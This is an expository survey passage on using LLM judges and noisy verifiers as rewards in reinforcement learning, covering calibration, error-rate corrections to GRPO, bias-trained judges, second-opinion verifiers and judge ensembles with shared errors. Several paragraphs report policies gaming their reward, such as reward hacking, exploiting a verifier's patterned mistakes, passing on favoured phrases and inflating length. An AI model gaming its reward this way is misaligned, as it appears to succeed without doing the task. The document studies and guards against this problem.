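When a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge chose between correct and incorrect responses, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025, compared with 0.131 for the judge's stated confidence and 0.202 for the level of agreement among ten verdicts. On RewardBench, where the judge was usually right, the probe was underconfident, and its ECE of 0.067 was worse than the 0.045 for stated confidence.

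On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark, the probe's ECE was roughly half that of the same judge's stated confidence (0.077 versus 0.145), yet both methods ranked right verdicts above wrong ones only 58% of the time. The better calibration helps when deciding which verdicts to send to a person, but it gives a policy little to learn from.

A probe can also serve as the judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), probes on a 1.7-billion-parameter model's activations predicted whether a response met each rubric criterion. A policy trained on their scores outperformed one trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts, and the probes used far less judge time. The experiment covered one family of policies and one training setup. Probes also need labelled examples and access to the judge's activations, and a developer may have to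 retrain them whenever the judge changes.

### Estimating error rates from a few labels

For pass-or-fail judges, the closest equivalent to calibration is to estimate the two error rates from a labelled sample and correct the overall pass rate. If the judge accepts a share q of responses, the true success rate s is

$$s=\frac{q-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

The Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects a judge's acceptance rate for its false positives and false negatives. If a judge with a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate accepts 55% of responses, the estimated true success rate is 50%. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the two measured rates. If the false positive rate was measured on only 40 labelled bad responses, it could plausibly be 30%, which would lower the estimated success rate to 42%.

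*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating the success rate and both of the judge's error rates together. The method uses a small set of responses with human labels and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts, and it keeps each error rate within a 75% interval calculated from the human labels. If the judge accepted 8 of 40 bad responses, for example, the estimated false positive rate would have to lie between roughly 14% and 29%. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Estimating separate rates for different levels of judge confidence gave reductions of up to about 30%.

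Shen and colleagues designed the method for evaluation. It corrects an average over many responses but does not change individual rewards. Other methods use the estimated rates in the policy update. During training, Shen and colleagues' method could help a developer check whether true success is rising along with the reward, if the developer collects new labels as the policy changes.

### Calibrated Decision Rewards

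In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor published a test of a calibrated judge during training. They built the judge themselves at the company FuturixAI. It is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added output layer that gives probabilities for a set of named options without generating text. For each response, code averaged the judge's probability that the final answer was correct over both option orders, then applied the Platt correction. The judge's input never included the reference answer. The abstract mentions calibration with about a hundred labels, but the judge used in the training runs was calibrated with 1,024, all for four other models' answers to mathematics problems.

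The policy was Qwen3-1.7B. It trained for 100 steps on 5,584 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. The advantages were not divided by the standard deviation, so the probabilities kept their scale. Four runs differed only in the reward, and the untrained model provided a fifth result:

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average response length on MATH500 (tokens) |
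|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 837 |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 863 |
| Ordinary judge, token probabilities | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 856 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 1,056 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 1,049 |

The calibrated judge did about as well as the answer key on MATH500, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.75 points worse to 1.5 points better. On the hardest level of MATH500, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. The random-reward control makes it unlikely that training on just any reward would have produced these gains.

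It is less clear whether calibration produced them. The ordinary judge used the same underlying model and order averaging, and had its own Platt correction fitted to the same labels. Comparing the two judges therefore tests the added output layer and its training. No run left out the calibration steps. On the policy's own responses, the calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for the ordinary judge. The resulting policies differed by only 1.3 points, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains better policies.

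The calibrated judge also ranked responses better, which matters more inside a group. When only one of eight responses was correct, it gave that response the top score 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary judge. However, in 57% of groups the eight responses were all right or all wrong, so there was no correct ranking to learn.

The results on hard problems were weaker. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy for 50 steps on 1,758 problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. Training raised MATH500 accuracy to 74.1% with the judge's reward and to 75.3% with the answer key, a difference within the margin of error. The judge was overconfident on these problems. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame this overconfidence for the shortfall and suggest recalibrating the judge with about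 a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

The narrow gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is a more likely cause than a uniform overestimate, which would cancel when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Correct answers received an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap of 0.32 compared with 1 under the answer key. Part of this narrowing was deliberate, because the reward in this run also gave partial credit for the steps before a response's first error. Recalibration might widen the gap, but a Platt correction could not improve the judge's ranking of final answers. Adding the partial credit to the answer key instead gave 75.7%, too close to the result with the answer key alone to show a benefit.

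There was no sign of reward hacking. The average reward in the main run stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy, but the run lasted only 100 steps, and some exploits in other experiments took several hundred to emerge. Each reward had only one training run, the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and every problem was in mathematics, where an answer key was available anyway. The method would be most useful on tasks without an answer key, but the calibration may not carry over to them. In tests without training, the correction fitted to mathematics reduced the judge's ECE on code only from 0.162 to 0.142, while a new correction fitted to 100 labelled programs reduced it to 0.090.

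### Judges trained to resist bias

Calibration leaves the judge's preferences in place, so two teams tried to train them away. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, built about 16,000 training examples from existing judgments, some with changes to the order, length or formatting of the answers. Training had three stages. The judge first learned to apply a written rubric, then to prefer a stronger judge's verdicts over a weaker one's, and finally went through GRPO with a reward between 0 and 2. A correct choice between two answers earned 2, and a rating g′ earned

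$$\max(0,\;2-|g-g'|)$$

where g is the reference rating. Yang and colleagues call this a consistency reward, but the formula compares each judgment with a reference rather than with the judge's other judgments.

The 8-billion-parameter version agreed with human labels on 76.8% of one test set, up from 69.6% before training. Its separate ratings of two answers matched its direct comparison of them 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6%, so the two methods still disagreed on about a third of pairs. These results don't show how often padding or reordering an answer changes the verdict.

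Zhou and colleagues measured that more directly with their benchmark of 12 biases. For training, they took pairs of responses and had GPT-4o write additional bad responses that contained subtle errors but had a feature judges tend to like, such as length or confident wording. GPT-4o checked the results and discarded 11.9%. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, first learned from a small set of GPT-4o's explanations and was then trained with GRPO. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the better response and lost 0.5 for breaking the output format. The table compares three versions of the judge by their bias score on the benchmark, where lower is better.

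| Judge | Accuracy before edits | Accuracy after edits | Bias score | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 37.1% |
| Trained without the biased examples | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
| Trained with the biased examples | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |

Ordinary judge training accounts for more than a third of the reduction in bias, and the biased examples account for the rest. The biased examples also lowered general accuracy somewhat, as the JudgeBench column shows. The same approach reduced bias in reward models that output only a score. The bias score of one based on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.2% to 9.3%.

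The judge's accuracy after the edits is suspiciously high. The edits are meant to be irrelevant to quality, so an unbiased judge should be about equally accurate with and without them, but this one was 5.3 points more accurate with them. In both the training data and most of the benchmark, the attractive feature appears in the worse response, so the judge may have learned to treat length or confident wording as a sign of a bad answer. The bias score doesn't capture this because it counts only verdicts that change from right to wrong. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to write answers that are too short or too hesitant.

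Neither team used its judge to train a policy, so it is unknown whether these judges are harder to exploit. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited some judges that had performed well on fixed responses.

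## Correcting for known errors and combining judges

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs can adjust the reward to compensate. Developers can also have a second judge check either the doubtful verdicts or every response. Researchers have tested both approaches in training, and the gains were typically a few points.

### The backward correction

For a pass-or-fail verifier with random errors, the expected observed reward is FPR + J r\*. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J therefore recovers the intended reward on average:

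$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, J is 0.7, so a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. Good responses then average 1 because they pass 90% of the time, and bad responses average 0 because they pass 20% of the time.

The correction leaves individual wrong verdicts in place, so a bad response that passes now gets 1.14 instead of 1. The corrected rewards also become noisier as J shrinks, because the gap between a pass and a fail is 1/J. With 40% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is 0.1, a pass becomes 6 and a fail becomes −4. A good response still averages 1, but the standard deviation is 5. The correction increases the difference in average reward between good and bad responses by the same factor as the noise, so it adds no information about which responses are good.

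Standard GRPO cancels the correction completely. If three of eight responses pass, the corrected rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.69, so a passing response gets an advantage of (1.14 − 0.25)/0.69, or +1.29. The uncorrected rewards give the same advantage, because GRPO's standardisation removes the offset and scale of the rewards. The correction therefore has to come after the standardisation or replace part of it.

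El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, tried two replacements for GRPO's usual normalization. The first, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. The second also divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. The code calculates this estimate by taking the variance of the corrected rewards and subtracting the part that verifier errors should contribute. The estimate is unreliable in small groups. When one response in eight passes under the 20% and 10% error rates, the estimated variance is about −0.09. The code replaces a negative estimate with a small positive floor, which then determines the size of the advantages.

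The team tested the Dr. GRPO version by flipping correct verdicts at known rates while training small models on GSM8K. The table shows final accuracy. With clean rewards, the Qwen model reached 74.3% and the Llama model 65.7%.

| False positives / false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B: uncorrected / corrected | Llama-3.2-1B: uncorrected / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% / 71.8% | 60.1% / 70.6% |
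| 10% / 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% / 71.2% | 59.8% / 71.0% |
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% / 70.6% | 53.0% / 68.5% |
| 30% / 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% / 68.3% | 50.2% / 54.7% |
| 40% / 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% / 56.3% | 35.0% / 38.5% |

The correction also helped three larger models on MATH, by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

It is odd that the Llama model did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones, since a perfect correction would only reproduce the clean update with extra noise. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a form of regularisation. The algebra suggests a simpler possibility. They used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the corrected advantage in Dr. GRPO is

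$$\hat r_i-\bar{\hat r}=\frac{\tilde r_i-\bar{\tilde r}}{J}$$

This is the uncorrected advantage multiplied by a constant. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, also cancels any overall rescaling of the gradient. With Adam, the constant mainly affects the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which noise shifts towards the penalty. Dividing by J restores the balance that the developer chose for clean rewards. If that balance gave the penalty too much weight for the Llama model, giving the reward more weight would improve the model even beyond the clean result.

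A developer could get the same balance by multiplying the penalty's weight by J. In a run with no penalty, the correction should change very little. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty would therefore be a useful control.

### Gains with real reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues then replaced the artificial flips with verdicts from existing reward models, whose scores they converted to pass or fail. To estimate these models' error rates, they set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than these edits, which would make the estimated false positive rate too low.

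| Task | Reward model | J | Qwen3-0.6B: uncorrected / corrected | Llama-3.2-1B: uncorrected / corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.6% / 74.9% | 64.0% / 68.5% |
| GSM8K | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.9% / 73.2% | 52.5% / 59.2% |
| APPS (programming) | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.0% / 10.5% | 8.6% / 8.7% |

The largest gain is 6.7 points, compared with 15.5 under artificial noise. All six differences favour the correction, which is encouraging, but another of the team's experiments suggests that single runs can vary by several points. In that experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards and then standardised them as usual. By their own proof, the advantages should have been identical to those in plain GRPO, yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. They read the fall as evidence that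 correcting the mean alone is harmful, but it is more likely to be variation between runs. Replacing the standard deviation as well gave gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points, both smaller than that 3.7-point fall.

Errors in the estimated rates are less of a concern. If J is really 0.46 and the estimate is 0.55, every advantage is about 16% too small, which is a minor error in the step size. The need for labelled problems is a larger drawback, because anyone with reference answers to 1,494 problems could also use them for training with an ordinary answer checker.

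### The forward correction

Cai and colleagues developed their own backward correction and a "forward" one that needs only the false negative rate. The names come from supervised learning with noisy labels. There, according to *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026), a forward correction adjusts the model's prediction instead of the label, converting the probabilities of the true labels into probabilities of the noisy ones. Reinforcement learning has no predicted label to adjust, so the forward version reweights the ∇ log π terms in the policy gradient.

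One pair of weights with the required property is FNR for a pass and −(1 − FNR) for a fail. With 10% false negatives, these are 0.1 and −0.9. A good response passes 90% of the time, so its average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero. If the false positive rate is 20%, a bad response has an average weight of 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or −0.7, which is −J. The update therefore pushes away from bad responses with strength J. Computing the weights requires only the false negative rate, and because they are not divided by J, they stay small however noisy the verifier is.

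These weights are the observed reward minus 0.9, and subtracting the group mean would cancel that constant. Gupta and Joshi report that this is why this correction, too, comes after group normalisation. The cancellation also means that, when errors are random, subtracting the mean without any correction already gives an average update in the right direction. The derivation therefore gives little reason to expect the forward correction to do much better than uncorrected GRPO in that case.

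Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rule's rejections. Suppose the rule accepts 40 of 100 responses, all of them correct, and the small model finds that 15% of the other 60 are correct too. The rule has missed 9 of 49 correct responses, a false negative rate of about 18%. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of rejections was enough.

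They report that when false negatives depended on the answer's format, the score was 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real verifiers, the correction gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. Uncorrected noise also lowered a Llama-3.2-3B policy's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions outside the training task, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### When errors depend on the question

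Both corrections assume that a verifier has one false-negative rate for all good responses and one false-positive rate for all bad ones. Suppose the verifier has a J of 0.9 on 90% of the prompts and a J of −0.1 on the other 10%, where the answer keys are wrong. The average J is 0.8, so a single correction multiplies every advantage by 1.25. On the prompts with wrong keys, the update still points the wrong way and is 25% larger.

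This seems to be why the forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang used wrong labels based on the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi note that it failed even with the true error rates. Rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for different kinds of prompt, which would help if a developer could tell the kinds apart. But when the answer key is wrong for one problem in ten, finding those problems amounts to repairing the key.

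Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can exploit. There is little reason to expect either to work, because both formulas give a response that passes by including a favoured phrase the same corrected reward as one that passes on merit.

### Noise-aware group weights

A correction with one constant treats all groups alike, although a single wrong verdict matters more in some groups than in others. S-GRPO, from Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, reduces the influence of groups that are easily corrupted. It assumes that the verifier flips each verdict with the same probability p, whether the response is good or bad. If a share μ of the group passes, the estimated true success rate is

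$$t=\frac{\mu-p}{1-2p}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. S-GRPO then multiplies every GRPO advantage in the group by

$$w=(1-2p)\sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

This weight minimises the expected squared difference between the weighted advantage and the true one. The observed and true advantages each have a variance of 1 before weighting, so the expected squared difference is w² − 2wc + 1, where c is their correlation. This is smallest when w equals c, so each group counts in proportion to how well its observed rewards should correlate with the true ones.

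The table shows the advantage of a passing response in a group of eight.

| Passing responses | GRPO | S-GRPO, p = 0.10 | S-GRPO, p = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | +1.11 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | +1.25 | +0.98 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | +1.01 | +0.87 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | +0.80 | +0.70 |

When p is 0.15, a verifier would accept, on average, more than one of eight wrong responses. If only one response in a group of eight passes, that is therefore no evidence of success, and S-GRPO ignores the group. El Mansouri and colleagues' variance estimate can be negative in the same situation. Their method then divides by a small floor value, which enlarges the advantages instead of removing them.

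Ignoring lone successes can remove most of the mixed-score groups on hard prompts. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and the verifier is accurate, about 83% of the mixed-score groups contain exactly one success, and S-GRPO with p = 0.15 would discard all of those. Whether that is sensible depends on how many lone successes are real, and the developer has to guess p.

Shen and colleagues tested S-GRPO by randomly flipping the rewards of individual responses. With 10% of rewards flipped, GRPO learned much more slowly than S-GRPO. With 20% flipped, GRPO showed no meaningful learning in the first 100 steps, while S-GRPO kept improving.

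This result is good evidence that S-GRPO learns faster under this kind of noise, but weak evidence that GRPO cannot learn at all. Several differences between the experiments could explain why Lv and colleagues' policy learned well even with 40% flips. Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a question together and trained with PPO. Shen and colleagues flipped responses separately, which makes about 83% of unanimous groups of eight look mixed at a 20% flip rate, and GRPO's standardisation then gives those groups full-sized advantages. Shen and colleagues also reported only 100 steps. At a 20% flip rate J is 0.6, so the theory of random errors predicts slow learning rather than none, and Rad and colleagues' policies did improve over 1,410 steps under heavier individual flips.

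S-GRPO also improved results without artificial noise. Averaged over four mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 56.0% with S-GRPO and 51.5% with GRPO, and two smaller models gained 1.5 and 3.4 points. The rule-based checker was presumably fairly accurate, but Shen and colleagues also count a correct answer with faulty reasoning as an error. They cite rates of such reasoning from 3.5% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark. The tests scored only final answers, so whether the reasoning improved is unknown. Each result is the average of a run's three best checkpoints, which inflates the results of methods whose scores fluctuate.

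### A second opinion on rejections

The corrections above use only the verdicts that a verifier has given. A second verifier can add information, and running it only on the verdicts most likely to be wrong saves compute. Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, so *TinyV* keeps their acceptances and sends only their rejections to a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model takes the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input, and classifies the policy's answer as correct ("True") or incorrect ("False"). If the answer is classified as correct, the response gets the full reward.

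To train this model, the team had two larger language models label answers that a rule had rejected, then added synthetic examples of correct answers in unusual forms. The training set had 159,000 examples, half of them correct. A version that wrote out an analysis first was too slow for training.

When a judge misses correct answers, it can keep the policy from learning from some prompts at all. Early in one run, the rule found no correct response for 50% of prompts, while the larger models found none for 35%. With the rule alone, another 15% of prompts would therefore have produced no update, although the policy had solved each of them at least once.

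The team trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 problems known to cause false negatives. The table gives the results with the rule alone and with TinyV added.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: rule / TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rule / TinyV |
|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% / 68.7% | 62.7% / 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% / 73.4% | 79.8% / 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% / 43.4% | 48.2% / 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% / 32.4% | 38.0% / 37.0% |
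| Average | 51.8% / 54.5% | 57.2% / 60.0% |

TinyV added 6% to the training time. Most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the team chose because their answers are hard to check with rules. Without it, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. This difference may be partly due to the scoring method. Language models graded HardVerify-Math, while the rule graded the other tests, so a policy that had learned to write answers in forms only TinyV accepts would have lost marks on those other tests.

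An alternative that takes less compute is to train only on problems whose answers a rule can check easily. With Qwen2.5-7B, this averaged 49.2%, lower than the rule alone achieved on the harder-to-check problems.

Huang and colleagues tried a similar combination. Gupta and Joshi report a gain of 2.3 points for 25.7% more training time.

Gupta and Joshi also point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. That rate matters because a response now passes if either verifier accepts it, so the combination accepts every wrong answer the rule accepts and possibly more. Suppose the rule misses 14% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the small model accepts four-fifths of the missed answers but also 3% of wrong ones. J rises from 0.86 to 0.94, but on a prompt that the policy solves 5% of the time, 37% of accepted responses are now wrong, up from none. If the small model's mistakes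 follow a pattern, the policy can also learn to exploit them, as happened with the verifier that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned.

Test suites and other partial checks have the opposite weakness: their rejections are reliable, but they can pass wrong responses. Xu and colleagues propose learning only from the rejections, so that a wrong response that passes is not directly reinforced. The amount of signal then depends on how many wrong responses the check catches. Public programming tests catch most of them, but a language model looking for mistakes in olympiad solutions catches only about one in ten.

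### Two judges in one reward

For open-ended tasks, no verdict is reliable enough to accept unchecked, so a second judge has to score every response. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues first measured how much the choice of a single judge matters, using the five policies they had trained on the same medical rubrics with different judges. They tested each policy on the English part of HealthBench with room for long responses, and retested most of them on 1,000 prompts with responses limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters.

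| Training judge | Score, long limit | Score, short limit | Average characters | At least 4,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.257 | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.296 | 3,869 | 43% |

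Changing only the judge moved the score by 4.3 points out of 100, about as much as the model gained from training with the worst judge. Training with any judge in the length comparison made responses much longer. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B did well when the limit was long enough for it to finish, but it scored below the untrained model under the short limit. The policy trained with Gemini wrote the shortest responses and rose from last place to second under the short limit. A ranking of judges can therefore depend on how long the test allows responses to be.

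Some of the extra length was unnecessary. When Liu and colleagues added a length penalty to GPT-4o-mini's reward, the average response shrank to 1,815 characters and the short-limit score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

They then combined judges in pairs. Averaging the ratings of Gemini and DeepSeek gave a policy that scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 obtained with each judge alone, so averaging worked less well than using only the better judge.

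Their method, RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles), makes two changes to plain averaging. The first gives more weight to a confident judge. Each judge rates the response from 1 to 5. Code computes the probability-weighted average rating and its variance V, and gives the judge the weight

$$c=\frac{1}{1+V}$$

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a rating of 3. Its average rating is 3.9 and its weight is 0.92. A second judge splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5, so its average rating is 3 and its weight is 0.2. The combined rating is 3.74, compared with 3.45 for a plain average.

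The second change removes responses on which the judges disagree strongly. In the medical runs, this meant a gap of more than 1.2 points on the five-point scale, which affected about 5% of responses. The code replaces the reward of such a response with the mean reward of the others in its group, so its advantage is zero.

| Judges | How the ratings were combined | HealthBench, long limit |
|---|---|---|
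| Best single judge | – | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

The policy trained with confidence weighting alone did slightly worse than the policies trained with either judge alone. With both changes, the policy beat every single-judge policy, with no overlap in confidence intervals, and scored highest on all seven HealthBench themes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the judges' complementary strengths. For example, the policy trained with DeepSeek was better at communication and emergency referrals, while the one trained with GPT-4o-mini was better at expressing uncertainty.

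GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, but RaRE still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the responses.

The results are sensitive to details, though. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, dropping disagreements but using plain ratings gave a score of only 0.295. Policies trained with two other confidence measures scored below the untrained model. The cut-off also had an erratic effect: in short-limit tests with Gemini and DeepSeek, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 with 2% of responses dropped, 0.330 with 5% and 0.301 with 9%. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% should hurt and dropping 5% should help. Differences between training runs could produce this pattern, and the HealthBench confidence intervals don't account for them because they reflect only the choice of test prompts.

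The science experiment repeated each run with five random seeds. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant. The best cut-off in this experiment removed about 24% of responses.

Dropping responses on which the judges disagree can also discard useful warnings. Liu and colleagues note that one judge may correctly spot a safety problem that the other misses, and the policy then learns nothing from that response.

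### Shared errors between judges

If judges made independent mistakes, a large panel would be very accurate. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real panels fall short of this. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The correct label was the one that most people chose. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that n judges are worth is

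$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This is the same formula that gives the effective size of a group with clustered verifier errors. The average correlation ρ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five provided 1.96. As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so adding more similar judges could never raise the total above about 2.6 votes.

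All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The table compares the majority vote with the best single judge on this dataset and two others.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
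| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would together have reached about 94% accuracy on MNLI. Methods that weight the judges by accuracy or model their individual error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual combined accuracy and that estimate, even with access to the correct labels.

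The items may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, where the judges may share a defensible but less popular reading. But a test on RewardBench, where the panel was right far more often, also gave about two effective votes.

Adding a second judge still reduces error more than running the first judge twice. At Kohli's average correlation, two judges are equivalent to 1.44 independent votes, and their combined error variance is about 30% lower than a single judge's. Repeated runs of the Qwen3 judges in Yang, Hou and Yang's study had correlations of about 0.95, which makes two runs equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes.

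Training could make the correlation worse. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses fool only the first judge, 5% fool only the second and 1% fool both. Dropping disagreements removes the first two kinds from the update, which protects against exploits that work on only one judge. The third kind keeps its full reward, so the policy can still learn to produce it, and the two judges will agree more often as it becomes more common. Favouring long answers may be an error of this kind, because responses grew under both DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, and two judges that share this bias will rarely disagree about long answers.
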